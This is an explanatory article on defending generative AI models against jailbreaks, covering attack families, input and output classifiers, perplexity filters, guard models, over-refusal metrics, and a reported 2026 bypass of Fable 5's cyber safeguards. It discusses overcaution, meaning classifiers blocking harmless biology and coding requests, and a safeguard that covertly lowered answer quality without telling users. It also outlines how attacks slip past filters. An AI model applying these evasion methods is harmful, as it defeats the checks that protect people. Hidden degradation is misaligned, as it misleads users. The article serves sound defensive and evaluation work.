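# Defending generative AI against jailbreaks at the input, in the model and at the output

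## What a jailbreak is and where a defence can act

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video in answer to a prompt. Their developers train most of them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud, and often run separate filters around the model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards and obtains help the developer meant it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT soon after its release in November 2022. Developers have been blocking jailbreaks since then, but new ones keep appearing.

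The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the person using the system. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of why jailbreaks work, uses a definition that is easier to test. The attacker alters a request that the model refuses, submits the new version, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original request. A muddled answer that neither refuses nor helps does not count.

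Prompt injection, as the term is used here, is a different problem from jailbreaking. Someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows them when it reads the text. The user is often the victim. Telling a model to ignore instructions in third-party documents may protect that user, but it does nothing when the user is the one asking for something harmful. Writers use the two terms inconsistently. Simon Willison (2024) complained on his weblog that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Correia, Achjian and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking*, treat jailbreaking as a subclass of prompt injection and note that NIST's own usage varies from page to page.

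Some harmful requests succeed without a trick. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 harmful goals in plain wording to six models, with five tries per goal. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, gave a harmful answer to 58 of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o to 7 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to 5. Luo and Han suspect that some of these goals no longer fall under the providers' policies. If so, answering them bypassed no safeguard, and the remedy is to reconsider what the model should refuse. A detector of jailbreak tricks would not help, because these requests contain none.

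### The path of one request

Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant built on a model that another company hosts. When a customer types a message, the bank's software puts a system prompt before it, with standing instructions on the assistant's purpose and behaviour. The model receives both as one stretch of text and has only its training and any markers between the parts to determine whose instructions take priority. The bank can write the system prompt as it likes, add reminders, or wrap the customer's text in tags.

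The input check comes next. It may be a simple statistical filter or a guard model, which is a separate model that labels text as allowed or harmful. It examines the prompt, and the earlier conversation if its builders included that. It can block the request or let it through, and a related kind of defence rewrites the prompt before passing it on. Blocking a request here saves compute because the main model never runs, but the check happens before there is an answer to examine. An attacker can scatter fragments of a request through a long harmless text, and the fragments may not look harmful until the model puts them together.

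The model then processes the prompt layer by layer, computing numbers called activations. It uses the last of these to calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A defender with access to the model's internals can look for signs of harm in the activations, shift the probabilities towards a refusal, or stop the generation. Safety training also takes effect at this stage, by making the tokens that form a refusal more likely.

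A model generates its answer token by token, so an output check can start before the answer is finished. Anthropic's first system of this kind, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), pairs an input classifier with an output classifier that checks the answer as it streams out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that checks the prompt first and then the answer in batches of tokens, each together with the prompt. An output check has the large advantage of examining the text that would do the harm. Without the prompt, though, it can miss an answer written in code words that the prompt set up. A streaming check may also flag the answer after the customer has read the first few sentences. Holding back the whole answer until it has been checked avoids this, but adds the delay that *SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025),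 predicts for checks on finished answers.

After the answer has gone out, the operator can still use the log to find attacks that worked, repair the gap and close accounts. NIST also lists identity checks and limits on the number of queries among the measures available to an operator, which make prolonged trial and error harder.

### Why safety-trained models can still be jailbroken

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, and most later work starts from them.

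They call the first "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker looks for a prompt on which they conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a continuation that the model's earlier training makes very unlikely. The conflict is part of the training method. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, on a sum of terms, one of which covered safety. The sum rewarded answers that people preferred and penalised the model for drifting from its starting version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

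Mismatched generalisation, the second cause, arises because a model learns its abilities from an enormous and varied body of text, whereas safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly ordinary requests in ordinary language. The model can therefore follow instructions in formats, codes and languages in which it was never trained to refuse.

Wei and colleagues argue that making a model bigger solves neither problem. A bigger model trained on the same objective has the same conflict and more abilities for safety training to cover. For example, in 2023 they found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests in one common text encoding, while the more capable GPT-4 could and sometimes complied with harmful ones. Training against known attacks helped only against those attacks. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak they tried, but for each of their 32 main test requests, at least one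 other attack worked.

Those figures are now out of date. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Luo and Han found that well-known role-play prompts worked less well than asking directly, and in their pilot runs against the strongest proprietary models the published attacks almost never succeeded. However, these attacks were single messages written without knowledge of the particular defence. Wei and colleagues' explanation has held up better than the figures, but it remains a hypothesis because they could not inspect how the companies had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for the second cause, having found that combined techniques can succeed against a model that resists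 each one alone.

Wei and colleagues also argued for safety-capability parity, the principle that a safeguard should be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode. Taken literally, this would rule out filters that use little compute, but the requirement has proved less strict in practice. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, a classifier that computes only a weighted sum of the model's activations. Such a simple probe may be enough because the activations come from a large model that has already interpreted the text.

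The main families of attack follow from these weaknesses:

- Disguise presents the harmful request as some other task, such as a riddle or a piece of code to complete.
- Role-play asks the model to speak as a character whose rules conflict with its own.
- Encoding puts the request into a cipher, an odd spelling or a language that safety training barely covered.
- Optimised strings are sequences of characters, found by automatic search, that make a compliant answer more likely when added to a prompt.
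- Many-turn escalation begins with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one in small steps.

Many optimised jailbreak strings look like gibberish, and a statistical filter on the input can catch those. A jailbreak that escalates over several messages may be detectable only by a check that reads the whole conversation.

### Three ways of sorting defences

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, divide defences into prompt-level and model-level. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, a survey that also covers images, audio and video, use four levels: input, encoder, generator and output. (The encoder is the component that turns a picture, a recording or a text into the numbers the rest of the model works with.) Luo and Han's CASCADE study, which set out to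 test defences in combination, has six stages. Going by their definitions, the three schemes line up roughly like this:

| Six stages | What happens there | Two levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer cleans the data and trains the model to refuse | Model | Generator |
| Input guard | A filter or guard model blocks harmful prompts | Prompt | Input |
| Input modification | Software rewrites the prompt or adds safety instructions | Prompt | Input |
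| Inference | Software reads or steers the model while it runs | Model | Encoder or generator |
| Output refinement | A model inspects and revises the answer | Model | Output |
| Output guard | A guard model blocks harmful answers | Model | Output |

The two-level scheme is meant to record whether a defence changes the protected model, but Yi and colleagues count "proxy defense", in which a second model filters the first one's answers, as model-level even though the first model is unchanged. This grouping doesn't help the bank because it puts an output filter, which the bank could install right away, in the same category as retraining, which it cannot do. The four levels follow access more closely, since working on the input requires only the input, while working on the generator requires the model itself. CASCADE's stages are the most useful to a builder because they also separate blocking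 a prompt from rewriting it, and these two measures fail in different ways.

Every scheme for classifying defences has borderline cases. SmoothLLM is a defence that runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the answers. Luo and Han class it as input modification, Wang and colleagues class it as post-processing, and NIST gives it a category of its own. WildGuard, an open guard model, can check either the input or the output. The linear probe is the hardest to place. It sits inside the model, so by location it belongs to inference, but it runs while the answer is forming and judges whether the exchange has become harmful, as an output guard does. For such methods, it is more informative to know what text or numbers the defence has to work with, and what it can still stop, than which category it belongs to.

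### The basic measures

A guard model usually gives each text a score, say between 0 and 1, and acts when the score exceeds a threshold. In a hypothetical test, an input classifier receives 100 attacks, one for each of 100 harmful goals, and 1,000 harmless requests. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier blocks 90 attacks. The other ten reach the model, which refuses four and answers six. The attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the attack obtains a harmful answer, is therefore 6%. The classifier also flags 20 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 2%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the false positives to 5 (0.5%), but 25 attacks now reach the model, which answers 15 of them, so the attack success rate rises to 15%.

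An attack succeeds only if both the guard and the model fail. Wang and colleagues therefore separately report the share of attacks that get past the guard, regardless of how the model responds. In the example, 10% of attacks get past the guard at the lower threshold, while the attack success rate is 6%.

The number of attempts changes the result a great deal. One convention averages over all attempts. Another counts a goal as lost if any of N attempts succeeds:

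$$\mathrm{ASR}_{@N} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\max_{n \le N} I(Q_{d,n})$$

D is the set of harmful goals, Q with indices d and n is the n-th attempt at goal d, and I equals 1 if a judge, now usually another model, rates the answer harmful, and 0 otherwise. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the average would stay at 6% however often the attacker tried, while the second measure would reach 27% after five attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but more of them still raise the second measure, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. When Luo and Han raised the number of tries for their plainly worded requests from 5 to 80, Vicuna's rate went from 58% to 98%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 5% to 9%.

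Operators of live systems often don't know which requests were harmful, so they report a flag rate instead, which is the share of all traffic that the safeguard flags. In the test above, the flag rate would be 10% at the lower threshold, but only because a tenth of the sample was attacks and the filter flagged nearly all of them. Where almost all traffic is harmless, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. A team may first decide how many refusals it can tolerate, then measure how much protection the system gives at that level. For their first comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

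### Who controls which stage

A company that trains and hosts its own model can retrain it, read its activations, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its logs.

The bank has fewer options. It can write its own system prompt, rewrite prompts, and run any input and output checks it likes, which is why Luo and Han confined their experiments to defences that need no access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It cannot install a probe unless the host offers one. It also depends on the host's filters, whose settings it may not know and which the host may tighten for accounts with repeated violations. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. This gives the bank some control over the model's behaviour, but Yi and colleagues report that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is mostly harmless.

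Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs the model themselves controls the input, the model and the output, so external filters work only if that person chooses to run them. The downloaded weights do include the effects of refusal training, but a modest amount of further training on harmful examples can remove them. A developer who publishes weights therefore cannot rely on either defence.

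## Deciding what to block and how many false alarms to accept

Someone has to write down which requests the system should refuse before anyone can build a filter or train a model to refuse them. This is fairly easy for the bank's assistant. Its customers have no reason to ask about malware or pathogens, so the bank loses little by refusing both subjects entirely. It is harder for the company behind a general-purpose model, because some users need almost exactly the same help for honest work as an attacker needs. Such requests are called "dual-use" because the same answer can serve either purpose.

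### Sorting requests into categories

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed policy of this kind for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations may use, but has stricter classifiers around it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
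|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
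| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, teaching | Allow |

The prohibited category includes techniques that security teams regularly practise, such as evading detection or moving data out of a network. Anthropic acknowledges this but prohibits them because attackers gain far more from the help than defenders do. Whether a high-risk dual-use request is honest or criminal depends on who is asking and whether they have permission. A classifier cannot establish either from text alone, since anyone can claim to be a penetration tester.

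The rule on finding vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) is the oddest, because it depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that only top experts could otherwise find, but let it find those that many models can. A request may therefore change category when a competitor releases a better model. Requests are also hard to label in advance, because two people can ask the same question about different code, one with a trivial flaw and the other with a very obscure one.

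Anthropic also lists what these classifiers are not meant to catch, including fraud without a cyber element, cheating in games and web scraping. Separate classifiers cover some of these, and Anthropic does not consider the rest harmful. Without such a list, a tester may report a response as a jailbreak when nobody intended to block it.

### From written rules to a threshold

A classifier learns the policy from labelled examples, so any vagueness in the rules ends up in the labels. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one revision of such rules. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the rules to describe in detail the harmless uses to allow, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data based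 on the revised rules. They checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Users could ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

Even with good labels, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so someone has to choose a threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the company's choice as a "safety margin". The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

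The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If an attacker finds a wording that makes the classifier rate requests as slightly safer, those just over the blocking threshold get through, but these were probably harmless, and the clearly dangerous ones remain blocked. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and distinguishes it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of them.

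Some evidence suggests that the stricter safeguards worked. SC Media reported an internal Anthropic test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete an offensive task and could rewind whenever the system blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. But most of the tasks were simple, and the test measured all the safeguards together, so it does not show how much the wider margin contributed. As for the downside, Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

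### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful requests are rare, and this limits what a flag can mean. Take an illustrative service that receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, with a classifier that catches 95 of those. The share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}$$

where π is the share of requests that are harmful (here 0.001%), t is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches (95%), and f is the false positive rate. Two values of f give:

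| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Harmful requests caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 95 | about 1.9% |
| 0.38% | about 38,000 | 95 | about 0.25% |

Both rates come from real systems. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% for the successor system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial alongside the live service. Both figures include any correct flags, so using them as false positive rates may overstate the false alarms a little.

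The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for half the flags to be correct. The share of correct flags depends just as much on the number of harmful requests. If there were 10,000 a day instead of 100, and the classifier still caught 95% of them, about 66% of flags would be correct at the lower rate. An operator rarely knows how many harmful requests it receives, because it finds them largely through the classifiers it is trying to assess.

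Refusing flagged requests automatically can be acceptable even when most flags are wrong. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, one harmless request in 2,000 is refused, and in an ordinary chat the user can rephrase it and carry on. False alarms are a bigger nuisance in automated work. If an AI agent calls the model 200 times during a task and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% at that rate and 53% at a rate of 0.38%. Real errors aren't independent, because they fall repeatedly on people whose work is close to what the system blocks, while most users never see one.

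If people review every flag and each takes two minutes, the lower rate produces about 170 hours of work a day, enough for 21 full-time reviewers, who would find one harmful request in every 54 they read. At the higher rate, the service would need about 159 reviewers, and they would find one in 401. People who read hundreds of harmless messages in a row are likely to miss the harmful one, so the operator needs a further automatic check before anything reaches a person. If a second classifier kept 95% of the harmful flags and only 1% of the false alarms at the lower rate, about 90 harmful and 50 harmless requests would remain for review each day. This estimate is optimistic, because different classifiers often flag the same harmless requests.

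### What to do with a flagged request

Since most flagged users have done nothing wrong, the response to a flag matters nearly as much as the threshold. Refusing the request is the simplest option, but it denies help to honest users as well as attackers. Attackers can also use refusals as feedback, changing the wording until one version gets through.

The model can instead give a safe partial answer, for example by explaining how a class of attack works but leaving out the steps for carrying it out. This suits questions where only the detail is dangerous. But a classifier that produces only a score cannot write such an answer, so the operator has to trust the main model to judge which details to leave out. A patient user may also be able to combine several partial answers into a complete one.

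Anthropic hands flagged Fable 5 requests to a weaker model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch and later became Opus 5 for biology. The user sees a notice and usually still gets a useful answer, so each false alarm does less harm and the operator can flag more borderline requests. The method requires a second model that is useful but does not provide the dangerous help.

When Fable 5's safeguards identified a request as aimed at developing frontier language models, they at first limited the quality of the model's help without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and within days the company switched to a visible handover. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation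 that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. That is a real technical advantage, but affected users receive poor answers without knowing why. They are also unlikely to report mistakes, so the operator loses one of its better ways of finding false alarms.

Escalation sends the case to a person or a more expensive model. Someone then has to store the conversation, which many business customers dislike. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to Mythos-class models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, offered an alternative in which the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls and, by default, the customer does any human review.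 The customer's reviewer may know whether an employee really is a penetration tester, which Anthropic would struggle to find out.

Restricting the account is the harshest response and needs the strongest evidence. In the example with the lower false positive rate, closing an account after a single flag would penalise users for about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one. Repeated flags are better evidence, but a virologist can easily collect more than a careful attacker. For users like the virologist, it makes more sense to check who they are and then relax the safeguards. Anthropic now runs two such programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

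### Measuring over-refusal

Testers measure over-refusal by sending a model requests it should answer and counting the refusals, but choosing the requests is difficult. XSTest, an early benchmark, contains 250 hand-written harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench contains tens of thousands of similar prompts generated by language models. Both benchmarks are good at exposing a model that reacts to alarming words, but they don't estimate how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because ordinary users seldom write such prompts.

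Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, one prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime and the other for the crime's history. Among the older models on its leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 12.96 out of 100 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.5% of them but had a risk score of 74.39. The tradeoff between safety and usefulness varies by model, however. Claude 4 Opus had a risk score of 24.76 and refused under 2% of the harmless prompts.

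The scoring has a serious gap. Scale AI counts a harmful prompt as zero harm if a provider's external filter blocks it before the model can respond, but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A provider with a very aggressive filter could therefore score well on both measures while turning away many honest users.

A small anonymous test of the launch-era safeguards, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how far the choice of questions can move the result. The tester put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43, or 36%, distributed as follows:

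| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| School mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| School biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The over-refusal a tester found would have depended on the subjects chosen, because every school biology question was blocked and no mathematics or philosophy question was. None of the 15 computer security questions was blocked either, but this is weak evidence, because a true block rate of up to about 20% could still produce that result. These questions also tested knowledge, whereas a programmer is more likely to trigger the cyber classifier when asking the model to work on code.

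It is also debatable whether all 43 were errors. Anthropic had chosen to divert most biology and chemistry requests at launch, so the classifier was largely following that policy. To a biology teacher, though, the refusal was clearly a false alarm. A published false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the publisher also states the policy it used to decide which requests were harmless.

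Samples of real traffic avoid artificial questions and are the best guide to the average user's experience. But they can obscure the effect on small groups, since a service could block every question from virologists and barely change its average. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per session. If a classifier flags 0.25% of requests at random, about 5% of sessions with 20 requests will contain a flag. Anthropic's "fewer than 5% of sessions" and its earlier 0.05% of queries are therefore not directly comparable. A builder needs at least two tests, one on ordinary traffic and one on harmless requests from people whose work is closest to the blocked topics.

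### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The US government became involved in where to place that boundary three days after Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed some of the model's cyber safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon contacted officials on Thursday, June 11, and the government spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic now needed approval before offering Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

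Officials held that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and should have fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. According to Tom's Hardware, White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to do either and that the government had acted "reluctantly".

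Anthropic disputed how much the bypass had revealed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the demonstration Anthropic had seen involved a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. After further tests, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic classified this as a minor jailbreak that had reached only into the safety margin.

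Anthropic and the administration were partly judging different things. Anthropic assessed the answers that the researchers had obtained. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos, which suggests that officials were more worried about what else the same safeguards were blocking. Weaker models could produce the same answers, which is a good reason to worry less about those answers. It is less reassuring about whether someone could extend the technique, although no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

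Security researchers objected for another reason. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist, had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but did ordinary repair work, which the researchers then turned by hand into scripts for testing the repairs. She considered this normal defensive practice and thought no developer could block it without making the model worse at fixing software. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter against the controls. He told Axios that demonstrating a flaw can give attackers a blueprint but also helps defenders understand what to protect (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). The letter had nearly 150 signatories by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic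 crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Anthropic then trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour. It blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic said that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The company also admitted that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was wrong that nobody could block the behaviour but right about who would be affected by blocking it, since debugging is on Anthropic's own list of benign uses. Anthropic did not say how large the increase was, so it is impossible to weigh the extra false alarms against the benefit of closing a bypass that the company itself considered minor.

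Anthropic moved the boundary back in later versions. Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits for them, and Anthropic said that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that reduction came from permitting requests that the earlier policy had blocked. Anthropic still kept a wide margin, and acknowledged that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that total blocks fell by about a further 55% with Fable 5.2, released in November, whose safeguards Anthropic described as equally robust. These figures are all relative reductions, so readers cannot tell from them how many harmless requests are still blocked.

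## Screening prompts before they reach the model

An input check runs on every message, so it has to use little compute, and since almost every message is harmless, it has to raise very few false alarms. Methods range from a list of forbidden words to a large model that reasons through a written policy. Methods that use more compute take more account of what a prompt means, but they still miss some attacks that lighter ones catch.

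### Word lists and perplexity filters

A word list blocks any prompt that contains a listed word or pattern. It needs no training, runs almost instantly, and is predictable. But it checks only spelling, so a list with "kill" on it would block XSTest's harmless question about killing a computer process and let through a harmful request that is worded differently. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, notes that keyword filters also struggle with optimised strings, which can vary endlessly.

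Perplexity filters exploit the fact that many of these strings look like gibberish. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity combines these into one number for the whole text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability of the i-th token given the earlier ones. Predictable text has a low perplexity. If the log-probabilities in an ordinary prompt average −3, its perplexity is about 20, while a garbled string that averages −8 has a perplexity of about 2,980. But an attacker usually adds the string to a readable request. With 20 garbled tokens among 180 ordinary ones, the average is −3.5 and the perplexity is only about 33, which plenty of harmless prompts exceed. Filters therefore also score short windows of text. A ten-token window inside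 the garbled part still has a perplexity of about 2,980.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both the whole-prompt and windowed perplexity filters on harmful requests with optimised strings attached. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any bare request in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, so that only the added string could trigger the filter. Both filters caught nearly every attack on five open models. When the attack also optimised for low perplexity, the whole-prompt filter missed nearly all of the new strings, but the windowed filter still caught about 80%. Lowering the perplexity further made the attack ineffective.

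The filters did worse on harmless prompts. On a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt version flagged about 6% and the windowed version about 9%. The windowed version's rate was more than twenty times the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers. Jain and colleagues thought the filters flagged too many harmless prompts to be used for outright blocking, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

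Perplexity filters can wrongly flag harmless prompts. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and measured very high perplexities for code, mathematics, misspelt English, non-English text and very short phrases. The best single threshold in their test was about 1,000, and a single typo can push a sentence past that. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of about 137 for "This film is good" and about 1,045 for the same sentence with "goodd".

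A small classifier that used both perplexity and length did better, because the attacks were long and many of the harmless outliers were short. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written.

That second result has held up better than the first. A jailbreak in fluent prose has the same perplexity as other fluent prose, so the filter cannot detect it. In 2023, Jain and colleagues' optimiser could not produce strings that were both fluent and effective, but newer attack methods soon could. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the filter likewise worked extremely well on unreadable prompt injections and poorly on readable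 ones.

A perplexity filter may still be worth having because it can require very little extra computation. A model computes these probabilities anyway, so a company that hosts its own model can reuse them. The bank would need to get them from its host or run a small model of its own. Either way, a high score is better used to trigger a second check than to refuse the prompt, because a customer's typo can also raise the score.

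### Trained classifiers and guard models

Meta's Prompt Guard, introduced in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is a small classifier with 86 million parameters. According to Meta's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, its successor is designed to flag only prompts that explicitly try to override earlier instructions, whether or not they ask for anything harmful. A polite request for ransomware contains no such attempt, so Prompt Guard 2 can let it through while working as designed.

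Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on harmless web text and user prompts, known jailbreaks and injections, artificial examples, and attacks that its testers had used on earlier versions. It also changed the training objective to make the classifier fit the harmless examples less closely. On a private benchmark drawn from other datasets, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, while the first version caught 21.2%. This difference barely shows in the AUC, a common summary score, which rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt.

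Prompt Guard 2 takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre chip, and a smaller version takes 19 milliseconds. The model can process at most 512 tokens at once, so the operator has to split longer texts into segments, and each segment is another chance for a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per segment, a harmless document of 20 segments would trigger the filter about 18% of the time if the errors were independent. Meta warns that attackers may develop methods specifically to get past the classifier, and recommends training it further on the operator's own kind of prompts.

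Larger guard models are language models, usually with billions of parameters, that judge whether the request itself is harmful. *WildGuard* (2024) trains one such model on both plainly worded and disguised harmful requests, so that it learns to recognise the disguised ones too. On ten public benchmarks and a harder test built by its developers, the model performed about as well as GPT-4 or better, though GPT-4 is now a very old model to compare against. The drawback is the compute needed to run a second language model on every prompt.

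### Models that apply a written policy

The guards described so far learn the rules from their training data, so changing the rules usually means retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 with downloadable weights, reads the rules along with the text. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the operator writes a policy with its own categories, definitions and thresholds, and the model reasons about how the policy applies to the text before giving a label. The bank could write a page that allows questions about accounts and loans and forbids malware, and could revise it without collecting labelled examples. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that such a change takes hours instead of weeks.

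OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company began by giving a model policy-labelling tasks and rewarding it for matching correct human judgements. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled 46.3% of test items correctly, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because an item counted as correct only if the model judged it correctly under every one of several policies. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score about 47% if its errors were independent.

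OpenAI reports that, on complex risks, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reasons through a policy. This reasoning also takes time and compute, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs it in the background after the user has an answer. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, according to Maginative.

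A guard that follows written instructions may also follow instructions in the text it is checking. When OpenAI tested the two models as ordinary chatbots, the larger one resisted 73% of attempts to make it say a phrase that its system message forbade, and the smaller one resisted 51%. The models are intended for labelling, which this test did not measure, but the results are a good reason to try such attempts on the guard before relying on it.

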